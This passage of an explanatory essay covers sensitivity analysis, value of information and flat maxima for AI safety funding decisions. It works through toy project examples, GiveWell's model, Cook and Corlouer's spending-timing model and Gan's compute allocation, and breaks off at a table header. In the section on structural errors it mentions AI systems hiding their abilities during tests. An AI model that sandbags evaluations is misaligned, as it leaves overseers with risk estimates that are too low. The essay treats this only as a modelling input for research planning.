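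The remaining 20% of the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs. Both total indices include it, so they add up to 120%. For B and C, P explains all of the variance because it is their only uncertain input. By this measure, P is the most important input for every project.

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes several practical limits of Sobol indices. The standard version requires independent inputs, may need a vast number of model runs, and summarizes uncertainty by variance alone. In the paper's test on a model of material strength with ten inputs, one input explained about 70% of the variance. Switching to a measure that uses the whole distribution of results changed which input ranked second.

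Estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs, according to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014), but a spreadsheet that multiplies a few numbers can easily do that many. The assumed ranges are a bigger concern for AI safety, where hardly any data constrain them. The indices can change with the distributions chosen for the inputs (*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, 2018). If P were 5% or 15% instead of 1% or 19%, P's first-order index for A would fall from 55% to 36%, and the index for A's chance of success would rise from 25% to 51%.

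### Value of information

If a funder could learn every uncertain input before deciding, the expected gain would be the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = E[max over d of V(d, θ)] − max over d of E[V(d, θ)]

Here d is an option, θ is the set of uncertain inputs, and V(d, θ) is the value of option d when the inputs equal θ. In the first term, the funder learns the inputs before picking the best option, while in the second it has to pick the option that is best on average. The difference can't be negative, because the funder can ignore what it learns.

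The version for a single input θᵢ is the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI):

EVPPIᵢ = E[max over d of E[V(d, θ) | θᵢ]] − max over d of E[V(d, θ)]

The funder now learns only θᵢ and has to average over everything else. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of this information's expected value as a sensitivity measure back to the late 1990s. Most of the measure's later development took place in medical decision-making.

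Suppose the funder can afford one of the three projects, and only A's chance of success is uncertain. Without more information it funds A, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.00004 in expectation. If it could first learn A's chance of success, it would do one of two things:

- At 0.04%, A would cut the risk by only 0.000016, so the funder would switch to B and get 0.00003.
- At 0.16%, A would cut the risk by 0.000064, and the funder would keep A.

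The average of 0.00003 and 0.000064 is 0.000047. Learning the input therefore adds 0.000007 to the expected risk reduction, a gain of 17.5%. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, that gain averts 5,600 deaths in expectation. A funder who can avert a death elsewhere for $1,000 should pay up to $5.6 million to learn the input.

No real study would be certain to find the correct value. Suppose one finds it 80% of the time. If the study points to 0.04%, A's expected risk reduction falls to 0.0000256, and the funder switches to B. If it points to 0.16%, A's expected reduction rises to 0.0000544. The funder's average expected reduction is then 0.0000422, only 5.5% more than without the study. A study that was right less than about 71% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a bad result for A would leave A ahead of B.

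Information about an input also has no value if the funder's range for that input lies entirely on one side of the switching value, which for A's chance of success is 0.075%. A modeller who believed the true chance was either 0.08% or 0.12% would calculate an EVPPI of zero. Overconfidence about an input can therefore make research into it look pointless.

The value of research also depends on what a funder could learn from it. Straub and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. Research might improve the estimate of A's chance of success, but it can't reveal whether A will be the one project in a thousand that succeeds. Treating that outcome as something the funder could learn would overstate the value of research.

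### An input that explains the variance but is worth nothing

P explains more than half of the variance in A's score and all of the variance in B's and C's. But all three projects share P as an input, and a funder choosing among them picks A whether P is 1% or 19%, so learning P is worth nothing for that choice.

Straub and colleagues found the same pattern in a real decision. Switzerland had three candidate sites for a nuclear waste repository, and one criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising strongly affected that probability at all three sites, so its Sobol indices were large. But the same site had the lowest probability at every plausible rate, so the information value of the rate was zero. The information value of every other uncertain input in the model was also zero.

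Adding a funding bar can make learning P valuable again. At the earlier bar of $1,000 per death averted, the funder could avert 10,000 deaths by spending the same $10 million elsewhere. A averts only 3,200 if P is 1%, but 60,800 if P is 19%. The next table shows how many extra deaths the funder can expect to avert by learning each input before choosing.

| What the funder learns | Choosing only among A, B and C | With the outside option |
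|---|---|---|
| A's chance of success | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| P | 0 | 3,400 |
| Both | 5,600 | 8,720 |

With the outside option, learning both inputs is worth slightly less than the sum of what learning each one alone is worth. In other cases it can be worth more than the sum, so a funder can't always judge a set of research questions by valuing each one separately.

The value of learning P also depends on how much the outside option costs per death. It peaks at 14,400 deaths when the outside option costs about $310 per death, the same as A. It falls to zero if the outside option costs more than about $3,100 per death, because A is then the better choice at either value of P. It is also zero if the outside option costs less than about $160 per death, because A is then always the worse choice.

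A flood-protection model from Straub and colleagues behaves the same way. The decision, a hypothetical one based on intermediate results, was whether to build a single basin in Bavaria to hold floodwater from the Danube. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the basin's expected net benefit was about €7 million, and learning the size of indirect flood damage was worth up to €215,000. At 1%, the net benefit rose to €27.7 million and the value of that knowledge fell to almost nothing, because the basin was now clearly worth building. The Sobol indices were the same at both rates.

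### A test on GiveWell's charity model

Health economists routinely use these methods, but in 2022 one who worked at a large pharmaceutical company argued that most published models in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, lacked a proper analysis of uncertainty. To show what was missing, the economist rebuilt GiveWell's 2022 cost-effectiveness model, which has at least 124 inputs. GiveWell's best estimates put three charities close together at the top: Sightsavers (deworming), Helen Keller International (vitamin A supplements) and the Against Malaria Foundation (bed nets).

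A switching value showed, without any new research, that a mistake by GiveWell was unlikely to have changed which charity ranked first. GiveWell had left out the deaths that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents indirectly, beyond those from malaria itself. To match Sightsavers, the foundation would have had to prevent 1.44 indirect deaths for each malaria death it prevented. GiveWell judged from the evidence that the plausible maximum was about 1.

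The tornado diagram was less reassuring, because at least ten changes, each to a single input, put Helen Keller International ahead of Sightsavers. The most influential inputs were largely value judgements, such as how much to discount future years of life and how to weigh extra income against a longer life. Research can't settle these judgements, but a funder can check which side of the switching value its own judgement falls on.

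In a Monte Carlo simulation with 500 runs, Sightsavers and Helen Keller International each came first about a third of the time. Malaria Consortium rarely did, despite a fairly good average score. In runs where malaria was unusually deadly, Malaria Consortium's score rose, but the Against Malaria Foundation's also rose and stayed slightly higher.

The economist also estimated how much it would be worth to resolve uncertainty about individual inputs. The highest estimate was $10 million, for finding out whether old trials of vitamin A still apply where Helen Keller International works today. That figure assumed GiveWell would move all its money to whichever charity came out best. Because GiveWell divides its money among several charities, the economist cut the estimate to $1 million.

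These results illustrate the methods but are weak evidence about the charities. The economist set most of the ranges by intuition, at 5%, 20% or 50% either side of the estimate, and warned against acting on the results. Some of these choices probably affected the ranking. For example, the discount rate ran from 0% to 6% around an estimate of 4%, and this lopsided range may explain why Helen Keller International and the Against Malaria Foundation beat Sightsavers on average.

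### Sensitivity analysis in AI risk models

Murray and colleagues' 2025 method for modelling AI risk already collects what these analyses need, since its experts give a range for every input. Each simulation run uses all the inputs from one randomly chosen expert. This preserves some correlation between inputs, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step of an attack may be pessimistic about the others. The models leave out other links, such as how more attackers would probably try if attacks succeeded more often.

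Murray and colleagues propose using sensitivity analysis to decide which inputs deserve more research. One approach is to find the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper bound on the estimated risk, and another is to find where expert disagreement has the most influence. Murray and colleagues expect quantities such as the number of attackers to matter more than probabilities at first, because probabilities can't exceed 1 and quantities have no such limit. They leave the empirical results to a companion paper on cyberattacks.

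They also recommend experiments with a high value of information, meaning those that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. This criterion is closer to a Sobol index than to EVPPI. A study might change the estimated damage from cyberattacks tenfold without affecting any decision, if the risk remained far above or far below the level at which a company would withhold its AI system. Near that level, a much smaller change could change the decision. The threshold works like a funding bar, so the size of the risk matters to a company deciding whether to release a system, even when it cancels out of a funder's ranking of safety projects.

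### Errors in the structure of the model

All of these methods test the inputs of a given model, not whether the model has the right structure. Suppose that A, a technical project, can succeed only if B first gets a law passed. The three-project model treats them as separate, and varying A's chance of success over any range would not reveal the mistake. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath, 2026) lists structural uncertainty separately from parameter uncertainty, but its method for valuing health research leaves structural uncertainty out.

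Each scenario in the AI risk models covers only the routes to harm that its makers included. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a standard model of this kind would have a term for unknown routes, which they set to zero for simplicity. They also say that splitting an attack into smaller steps makes sensitivity analysis more informative but forces the modeller to specify how each step happens. An expert judging the attack as a whole might have allowed for routes that the detailed model misses.

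A modeller can turn some structural doubts into inputs. One example is the probability that tests understate what AI systems can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the systems hid their abilities. Murray and colleagues expect that this input would outweigh every other if their models included it, because understated test results would make all the risk estimates too low at once. A funder could also add a term for harm, or give some weight to a version of the model in which A depends on B. This works only for faults that someone has thought of, and the whole argument could still be flawed.

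An information value of zero is therefore reassuring only if the model is sound. Straub and colleagues took the zeros in the Swiss case as a sign that the erosion model was informative enough for choosing a site on that criterion. But if the model had left out a process that affects only the chosen site, the choice could have been wrong even with every information value at zero.

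## Why choices near the best are often almost as good

A wrong input can lead a funder to the wrong option with little loss of value, because other options are often almost as good as the best one. A flat maximum is a region around the best choice where other choices do almost as well. Flat maxima are common when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how to divide a budget. They give much less protection to a funder who has to pick one project from a short list.

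Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, gave a general argument for expecting flat maxima. They said decision analysts had already rediscovered these "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". They were interested in experiments that pay volunteers for correct answers to make them try hard. If the maximum is flat, a careless volunteer earns nearly as much as a careful one.

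In one of their examples, a volunteer looks at pairs of objects and says which is brighter. After each look, the volunteer has some probability in mind that the first object is the brighter one, and answers "first" if that probability is above a cutoff, p. Suppose that every probability from 0 to 1 comes up equally often, and that a right answer earns one cent and a wrong answer nothing. The average earnings per pair, in cents, are

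EV(p) = 1/2 + p − p²

The best cutoff is 1/2, which earns 0.75 cents. A cutoff of 1/4 or 3/4 earns 0.6875 cents, about 8% less, and any cutoff in between loses less than that. Even a volunteer who picked a new cutoff at random for every pair would lose only about 11%.

Moving the cutoff from 1/2 to 1/4 loses so little because it changes the answer for only a quarter of the pairs. The evidence in those pairs is fairly balanced, so the better answer is on average only 25 percentage points more likely to be right. Choosing the worse answer therefore loses an average of 0.25 cents in each of those pairs, or 0.0625 cents per pair across all pairs.

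### Why the percentage depends on the zero point

If a wrong answer costs a cent instead of nothing, the best cutoff earns 0.5 cents and a cutoff of 1/4 earns 0.375 cents, so the same mistake now loses 25%. The percentage changed because the zero point moved, not because the stakes are higher, since multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the percentage unchanged. If a right answer earned half a cent and a wrong one cost half a cent, the mistake would lose 0.0625 cents, exactly as in the first version, but that would be 25% of the best possible 0.25 cents.

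Winterfeldt and Edwards suggest comparing such losses with the most a volunteer could lose without answering wrongly on purpose. In the first version, a volunteer who ignores the objects and flips a coin earns 0.5 cents, so the most anyone could lose this way is 0.25 cents. The loss of 0.0625 cents is a quarter of that.

The funding bar, meaning what the same money would achieve elsewhere, is a funder's equivalent of the coin flip. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, project A averts 32,000 deaths in expectation and project B averts 24,000, so funding B instead of A loses 25%. But the same $10 million would avert 10,000 deaths elsewhere. Compared with that alternative, A gains 22,000 and B gains 14,000, so the loss is 36%. Either way, funding B averts 8,000 fewer deaths in expectation. Winterfeldt and Edwards similarly point out that a 1% loss on a $1 billion decision is still $10 million.

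### The argument from undominated options

The general argument applies to any choice whose payoff depends on an uncertain event. An option is dominated if another does at least as well whatever happens, and better in at least one case. Suppose a decision-maker discards every dominated option and any other option that would not be best at any probability of the event. Each remaining option is then best at some probability, so choosing it amounts to stating that probability.

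Each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the event's probability. If there are many options, the highest value available at each probability forms a smooth curve, and each line touches the curve where its option is best. A line that touches a smooth curve stays close to it for some distance on either side, so the option that is best at a probability of 60% is nearly the best at 50%.

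A payment scheme for forecasters shows how little a small error can matter. Suppose a forecaster who states a probability q receives 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − q² dollars if it doesn't. If the true probability is r, stating r earns the most on average, and stating q instead reduces average earnings by (q − r)² dollars. When the true probability is 50%, a forecaster who states 50% earns 75 cents on average, one who states 60% earns 74 cents, and one who states 70% earns 71 cents.

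The argument depends on having a continuum of options, or many closely spaced ones. Winterfeldt and Edwards acknowledge that it means little when there are about as many options as possible outcomes. With only a few options, the curve has corners instead of a smooth bend, and the next-best option may be much worse than the best.

### Why small errors cost so little

Calculus gives the same result for any choice of degree. Let V(x) be the value of choosing an amount x, and let x* be the best amount. If V is smooth and x* isn't at the edge of the permitted range, the slope of V is zero at x*. For a choice near x*, the loss is then approximately

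V(x*) − V(x) ≈ ½ |V″(x*)| (x − x*)²

where V″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The loss grows with the square of the error, so an error half as large costs a quarter as much, and an error a tenth as large costs a hundredth as much. The formula doesn't guarantee that a large error is cheap, since that depends on V″ and on the shape of the curve further out.

In *Thinking like an economist 24*, Pannell describes the profit from spreading lime on acidic soil in part of Western Australia. The best rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes came within 5% of the maximum profit. Near the best rate, the last bit of lime adds about as much to the value of the crop as it costs, so using slightly more or less makes little difference to profit, though using none is much worse.

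Pannell concludes that economists should report where the flat region lies and how wide it is, instead of a single best figure. The farmer can then choose within the region on other grounds, such as risk or available cash. The flatness also limits how much research is worth. A farmer who already spreads 2 tonnes gives up less than 5% of the maximum profit, so learning the exact best rate can't be worth more than that. Pannell's journal article *Flat Earth Economics* (2006) concludes that information for refining management decisions often has little value for this reason.

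Evidence on precision farming, which adjusts inputs to conditions in each part of a field, fits that conclusion. Babcock and Pautsch modelled a switch from uniform to variable fertilizer rates in 12 Iowa counties and found that it raised returns over fertilizer costs by only $1.52 to $7.43 per acre, before subtracting the cost of switching. A review co-written by Gandorfer, an agricultural economist, found that technologies for identifying the best input rate often bring farmers little economic advantage, and attributed this to flat payoffs.

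These results apply to refining a decision that is already roughly right. A study of whether lime works at all could be worth far more than one that changes the recommended rate from 2.7 to 3 tonnes.

### Models that give every factor the same weight

Psychologists found a similar insensitivity in linear models, which make predictions by multiplying each predictor, such as an exam mark, by a weight and adding the results. Researchers usually fit the weights to past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported comparisons in which he and Corrigan replaced fitted weights with equal ones, or with random ones that had the correct sign. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of these comparisons, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

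| What the model predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the human judges in all three cases and better than fitted weights in two. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes an even simpler model from the same work, which subtracts the number of arguments a couple has from the number of times they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of the 30 couples who called themselves happy and negative for all 12 who called themselves unhappy.

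Dawes links these findings to the flat maximum of Winterfeldt and Edwards. Different weighted sums of the same predictors tend to rise and fall together. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though their weights are reversed. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing which predictors matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

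The finding holds only if the model includes the right predictors, each pointing in the right direction, and puts predictors measured in different units on a common scale. Fitted weights also improve with more data, and according to Dawes they overtake equal weights at 15 to 20 cases per predictor. That may explain why fitted weights did clearly better in the table's first row. The psychiatric study had 78 patients for each of its 11 predictors, while the Illinois study had only nine students for each of its 10.

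Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, also derived a loss that grows with the square of the error in a weight. If the correct weight on a standardized predictor is 0.9, using 0.8 or 1.0 leaves an extra 1% of the outcome's variance unexplained. Wainer calculated that when the correct weights of unrelated predictors are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, setting them all to 0.5 loses an average of 1/96 of the variance per predictor. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, note that Wainer made errors in estimating the loss. Averaging the squared errors correctly gives 1/48, or about 2%, which is still small.

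This insensitivity can help people who build forecasting tools. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986), by Lovie and Lovie, argues that when several models predict about equally well, an organization can choose the one that is cheapest to develop and easiest to use. Its examples are models for scoring credit applicants and predicting sudden infant death.

### Why good predictions can still lead to a costly choice

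A funder only needs to choose a good project, not predict how every project will do. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) showed why choosing with equal weights can fail. Wainer's result assumes that the predictors are positively correlated, as exam marks and grades usually are. But a sensible funder first eliminates every dominated option, and among the rest, an option that is better in one respect is usually worse in another. The correlations then tend to be negative, and the weights matter much more.

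McClelland illustrates this with options that differ in two qualities, each scored from 0 to 1, where the squares of the two scores add up to 1. If the true weights are 75% and 25%, using equal weights leads to an option with 90% of the best option's value, while reversing the weights leads to one with only 60%. Even with many closely spaced options, doubling the error in the weights roughly quadruples the lost value.

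The losses can be larger when there are few options. Dawes presents the Denver police department's choice of ammunition as a success for equal weights because they led to a bullet that all sides accepted. A year earlier, McClelland had analyzed the same decision and found that only three bullets could rank first under any weighted sum of stopping power and safety. If stopping power deserved a weight of 70%, the bullet chosen with equal weights would have only 65% of the best bullet's value. The two accounts are compatible because the people involved disagreed about the weights and nobody could say what the true ones were.

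Stillwell and Edwards give an example with eight imaginary cars, rated out of 100 for four qualities. Removing the dominated cars leaves four. A buyer whose true weights are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% should choose a car worth 78.7 points. If the buyer weights the qualities equally instead, they choose a car worth 65.1 points, a loss of 17%, even though the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.90. So a high correlation between estimated and true scores doesn't guarantee that choosing the option with the highest estimated score will lose little value.

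Getting the weights in the right order often avoids most of the loss. Stillwell and Edwards propose ranking the qualities by importance and turning the ranks into weights. In the car example, weights of 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% are enough to put the right car first. McClelland reports a similar result for real cars that the Automobile Club of Southern California had rated on 11 qualities. Equal weights led to a choice 13% worse than the club's own weights did, while rank-based weights led to the same choice as the club's. Equal weights don't always fail, though. When Stillwell and Edwards reanalysed seven plans for desegregating Los Angeles schools, every weighting method they tried put the same plan first.

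These results apply to funders who rate projects on several criteria and add up the ratings, but not directly to models that multiply probabilities. In those models, an input that is ten times too high makes the score ten times too high, no matter how many other inputs there are.

### Dividing a budget between two research areas

A budget is a continuum of options, so it can have a flat maximum if returns diminish, meaning that each extra dollar in an area achieves less than the one before. Suppose a funder divides $10 million between interpretability (research into the inner workings of AI systems) and evaluations (tests of what they can do). A simple assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the money in an area adds the same amount of value. If interpretability receives a share x of the budget B, the total value is

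V(x) = w ln(xB) + (1 − w) ln((1 − x)B)

where w is the weight on interpretability, a measure of how much value a doubling of its funding adds. Moving a little more money into interpretability changes the value at a rate of w/x − (1 − w)/(1 − x). That is zero when x equals w, so the best split matches the weights. If the weights are 60/40, interpretability should get $6 million and evaluations $4 million.

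A funder who assumes a weight of q when the true weight is w will spend a share q on interpretability. The loss is

L = w ln(w/q) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the assumed weights, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It can also be expressed in money. Cutting the whole budget by a fraction c lowers V by −ln(1 − c), so a loss of L is as bad as losing a fraction 1 − e^(−L) of the budget and dividing the rest perfectly.

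| True weights | Loss from an even split | Loss from the reverse of the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 2% of the budget | 8% of the budget |
| 80/20 | 18% | 56% |
| 90/10 | 31% | 83% |
| 99/1 | 47% | 99% |

In the first row, the funder who splits the money 40/60 ranks the two areas in the wrong order but loses the equivalent of only $780,000 out of $10 million. Here too, the loss grows with the square of the error. The 40/60 split is off by 20 percentage points and loses four times as much as an even split, which is off by 10.

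The maximum stops being flat when the true weights are far apart. If they are 99/1, a funder who splits the money 1/99 wastes nearly all of it. An even split between two areas wastes at most half of the budget, which happens when one area has no value. With ten areas, an even split can waste up to 90%. An even split is therefore a reasonable hedge between two areas but a much weaker one among many.

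The logarithm also exaggerates the harm of giving an area very little funding. As an area's funding approaches zero, its value in the formula falls without limit, which can't be true of real research. The last row of the table is therefore more reliable as a warning about large differences than as an estimate.

### How quickly returns diminish

With linear returns, every dollar in an area achieves the same amount, so the best plan is to put all the money in the better area. The squared-error rule doesn't apply because the optimum isn't a smooth peak between the two extremes. If interpretability achieves 3 units per dollar and evaluations 2, a funder who puts everything into evaluations loses a third of the value. Square-root returns, where four times the money achieves twice as much, lie between the linear and logarithmic cases. In the next table, interpretability has 1.5 times the weight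 of evaluations in every row, and losses are again expressed as equivalent shares of the budget.

| Returns | Best split | Loss from an even split | Loss from the reverse of the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 60/40 | 2% | 8% |
| Square root | 69/31 | 4% | 15% |
| Linear | 100/0 | 17% | 33% |

The same error in the weights causes about four times as large a loss with linear returns as with logarithmic ones. Getting the shape of the returns wrong can therefore matter more than getting the weights slightly wrong. The shape also affects how much information is worth. Suppose the funder knows that one area has one and a half times the weight of the other, but thinks either is equally likely to be the better one. With logarithmic returns, the funder would split the money evenly, and learning which area was better would be worth about as much as a 2% larger budget. With linear returns,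 that knowledge would be worth as much as a 20% larger budget.

Diminishing returns are a reason to diversify even for a funder that is certain of its estimates and doesn't mind risk. Uncertainty alone is not a reason for a funder that maximizes expected value, because with linear returns it should still put everything in the area with the higher average value. With logarithmic returns, it should divide the money according to the average weights, so a funder that considers weights of 80/20 and 40/60 equally likely should split its money 60/40.

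Returns are nearly linear for a small donor, even in a field where they diminish, because a gift of $10,000 hardly changes what the next dollar achieves. How much the donor loses by choosing the wrong area then depends on how everyone else has spent their money. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is the area's weight divided by the money it already has. If the true weights are 60 for interpretability and 40 for evaluations, and other funders have split their money evenly, the next dollar achieves one and a half times as much in interpretability, so a donor who picks evaluations loses a third of the value they could have had. If the others have split their money 60/40 to match the weights, the next dollar achieves the same in both areas, and either choice is equally good.

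### Picking one project from a short list

When a funder can pick only one of A, B and C, an error causes no loss until an input passes its switching value. Beyond that point, the loss grows in proportion to the distance from the switching value, not to its square. In the opening example, the loss was thirteen times as large when A's chance of success was 0.01% as when it was 0.07%, because 0.01% is thirteen times as far below the switching value.

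A short list still offers some protection against ranking errors, because the projects easiest to confuse have similar true values. If one project is truly R times as good per dollar as another, choosing the worse one loses a fraction 1 − 1/R of the better one's value. A funder who picks the one with the higher estimate loses, on average, that fraction multiplied by the chance of a rank reversal. The table assumes unrelated lognormal errors in the two scores.

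| True ratio R | Loss if the order is wrong | Average loss, factor-of-ten errors | Average loss, factor-of-two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 25% | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 21% | 12% |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 90% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 99% | 8% | Below 0.001% |

For factor-of-ten errors, the average loss is highest when one project is about four times as good as the other, because projects that close are easy to confuse but differ enough for the choice to matter. When the errors are only a factor of two, the funder rarely makes a mistake that loses much value, because it can usually recognize a tenfold difference. The last column also roughly applies to factor-of-ten errors with a correlation of 0.9.

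Adjacent options on a real list may differ greatly in value, so the loss from ranking them in the wrong order depends on where in the list the mistake occurs. If the Center for AI Safety's scores are right, a funder who mistakenly picks the NeurIPS workshop over the social event loses 89% of the value per dollar, while one who confuses the trojan-detection prize with the undergraduate stipends loses only 13%.

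### Thresholds

A small funding error can cause a large loss when a project needs a minimum amount of money. Suppose a $5 million testing facility produces 3 units of value if completed and none otherwise, while other research produces 0.4 units per $1 million. A funder with $10 million does best by giving the facility exactly $5 million and the other research the rest, for a total of 5 units. If it gives the facility $5.5 million, the total falls to 4.8 units, a loss of 4%. If it gives $4.9 million and can't recover the money or add to it, the facility fails and the total is 2.04 units, a loss of 59%.

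Overshooting a threshold by 10% may lose little value, while falling 2% short can lose more than half of it. A funder that suspects a threshold should therefore aim above it, whereas near a smooth maximum it has little reason to favor either side. Similar jumps can occur when a law needs a certain number of votes or when a research team is too small to do the work. A model with smooth returns would not show these jumps, however carefully the funder varied its inputs.

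## How spending plans and expert rankings respond to changed inputs

Two published models partly test whether flat maxima occur in real AI safety decisions. They cover how fast a funder should spend its money and where an AI company should find computing power for safety research. In both, changing an input can greatly change the best plan, but the loss from keeping the old plan ranges from almost nothing to more than a quarter of the value.

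### When to spend money on safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. The funder wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks, to go well. Each year it can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or save the money and earn interest. Research and influence accumulate, and the chance of success rises with them along an S-shaped curve. The best schedule is the one that maximizes

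U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Cook's guesses include a starting fund of $4 billion that grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% later. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15% more influence.

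The next table shows the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030 under nine combinations of timeline and difficulty. It also shows how much of the best achievable U the funder would lose by spending 4% of its money every year, half on research and half on influence. At the time, funders of this work were spending at most about 3%.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
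|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Spend 25%; the 4% rule loses 27% | Spend 18%; loses 16% | Spend 15%; loses 11% |
| Medium | Spend 30%; loses 28% | Spend 12%; loses 13% | Spend 10%; loses 11% |
| Hard | Spend 35%; loses 11% | Spend 8%; loses 6% | Spend 5%; loses 2% |

The losses are minimums, because the search may have missed better schedules. Cook and Corlouer's figures are also inconsistent. For the middle case, their table implies that the best schedule is 15% better than the 4% rule, but their discussion gives about 30%. Their spending rates for the hard cases differ by a few percentage points between passages.

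The best spending rate varies sevenfold across the table, and how far a funder is from it is a poor guide to how much they lose. When AGI is hard and near, a funder following the 4% rule spends at about a ninth of the best rate but loses only 11%, because the chance of success is low whatever they do. When AGI is easy and near, the 4% rule is closer to the best rate but loses more than twice as much. A more sensible simple rule is to spend what the fund earns, which keeps the fund constant. The best schedule is generally 5% to 15% better than this rule.

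Timelines have shortened since 2022. The model's middle column matches the October 2022 forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, which had a median of 2040 and a 25% chance of AGI by 2030. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the heads of leading AI companies were suggesting human-level AI within two to five years. Company leaders have a stake in such forecasts, but by Todd's scoring they had overestimated progress only slightly. At medium difficulty, moving from the 2040 column to the 2030 column raises the best rate from 12% to 30% and doubles the loss from the 4% rule. Even the 2030 column is now out of date, because it describes a funder with eight years to prepare.

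The size of the fund changed even faster. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt within three weeks of the article's publication. In the model's standard case, halving the starting money cuts U by 31%, even with the best spending schedule. A poorer funder should also spend a smaller share each year, because it has to save before it can reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

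### Spending rules for uncertain inputs

In November 2022 Cook added a follow-up that replaced most of the single guesses with probability distributions. Cook then looked for simple spending rules that did well on average across many random draws. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after.

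The 4% rule is therefore at the edge of the best range when the funder is uncertain about almost everything, even though it could lose 28% in one of the nine specific cases. It may still be a poor choice for a funder confident that AGI is near. Cook also warned that the results came from few random draws, and the search for the best constant rate assumed an even split between research and influence.

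Part of the difference between the two exercises comes from the "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that lets the funder spend some of its remaining money at once. Cook and Corlouer left it out of the nine cases above but found in a separate test that it raised the best spending rate before the alarm. The follow-up included the alarm, and Cook expected that removing it would raise that rate, which is the opposite effect.

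The results of the original fire-alarm test also depended on the unit of money, a flaw that changing the inputs would not have exposed. Research grew with spending to the power 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. Spending $100 million a year therefore produces about three times as much research before the alarm as after it if money is measured in millions of dollars, but 100 times as much if it is measured in dollars. The follow-up removed this dependence by using the same power in both periods.

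A different model structure can matter as much as a different timeline. The forum essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also treats all donors to AI safety research as one funder. In its model, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI arrives soon, compared with as much as 35% in Cook and Corlouer's. The essay concludes that short timelines probably call for faster spending "if this model is correct", but it also says that the model is not correct.

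Funders who spend early because they expect short timelines may also waste less than these models imply. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that work aimed at an early AGI builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AGI comes later. It adds that some work for long timelines, such as developing AI safety research in China, also has to start now.

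### Where a lab's safety compute should come from

AI companies need computing power (compute) to develop stronger models, study safety and serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asked whether the compute for more safety research should come from developing models or from serving customers.

The baseline covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At full speed, the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the chance of losing control of AI is 75%. Gan takes that probability and the length of the period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as assumptions. A regulator then minimizes the risk while ensuring that customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would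 have received during the period and that no AI milestone arrives more than 12 months late.

Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the services they get but doesn't delay any milestone. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous stage, so a given amount of safety compute cuts 25% more hazard. But it also delays the end of the period, when capability research no longer needs its half of the compute. Customers lose a lot from that delay if they could use the freed compute, but little if they couldn't because the company built its machines for training models.

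In the baseline, customers are therefore the cheaper source if they receive more than 63.5% of compute after the period ends, and capability research is cheaper if they receive less. Their share rises to 95% if all the freed compute goes to them and stays at 45% if none does.

The next table shows the chance of catastrophe under the best plans Gan found. A constant plan never changes its shares of compute, while the others change them as AI reaches set milestones.

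| Plan | All extra safety compute comes from customers | Research cuts allowed, customers can use all freed compute | Research cuts allowed, customers can use none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
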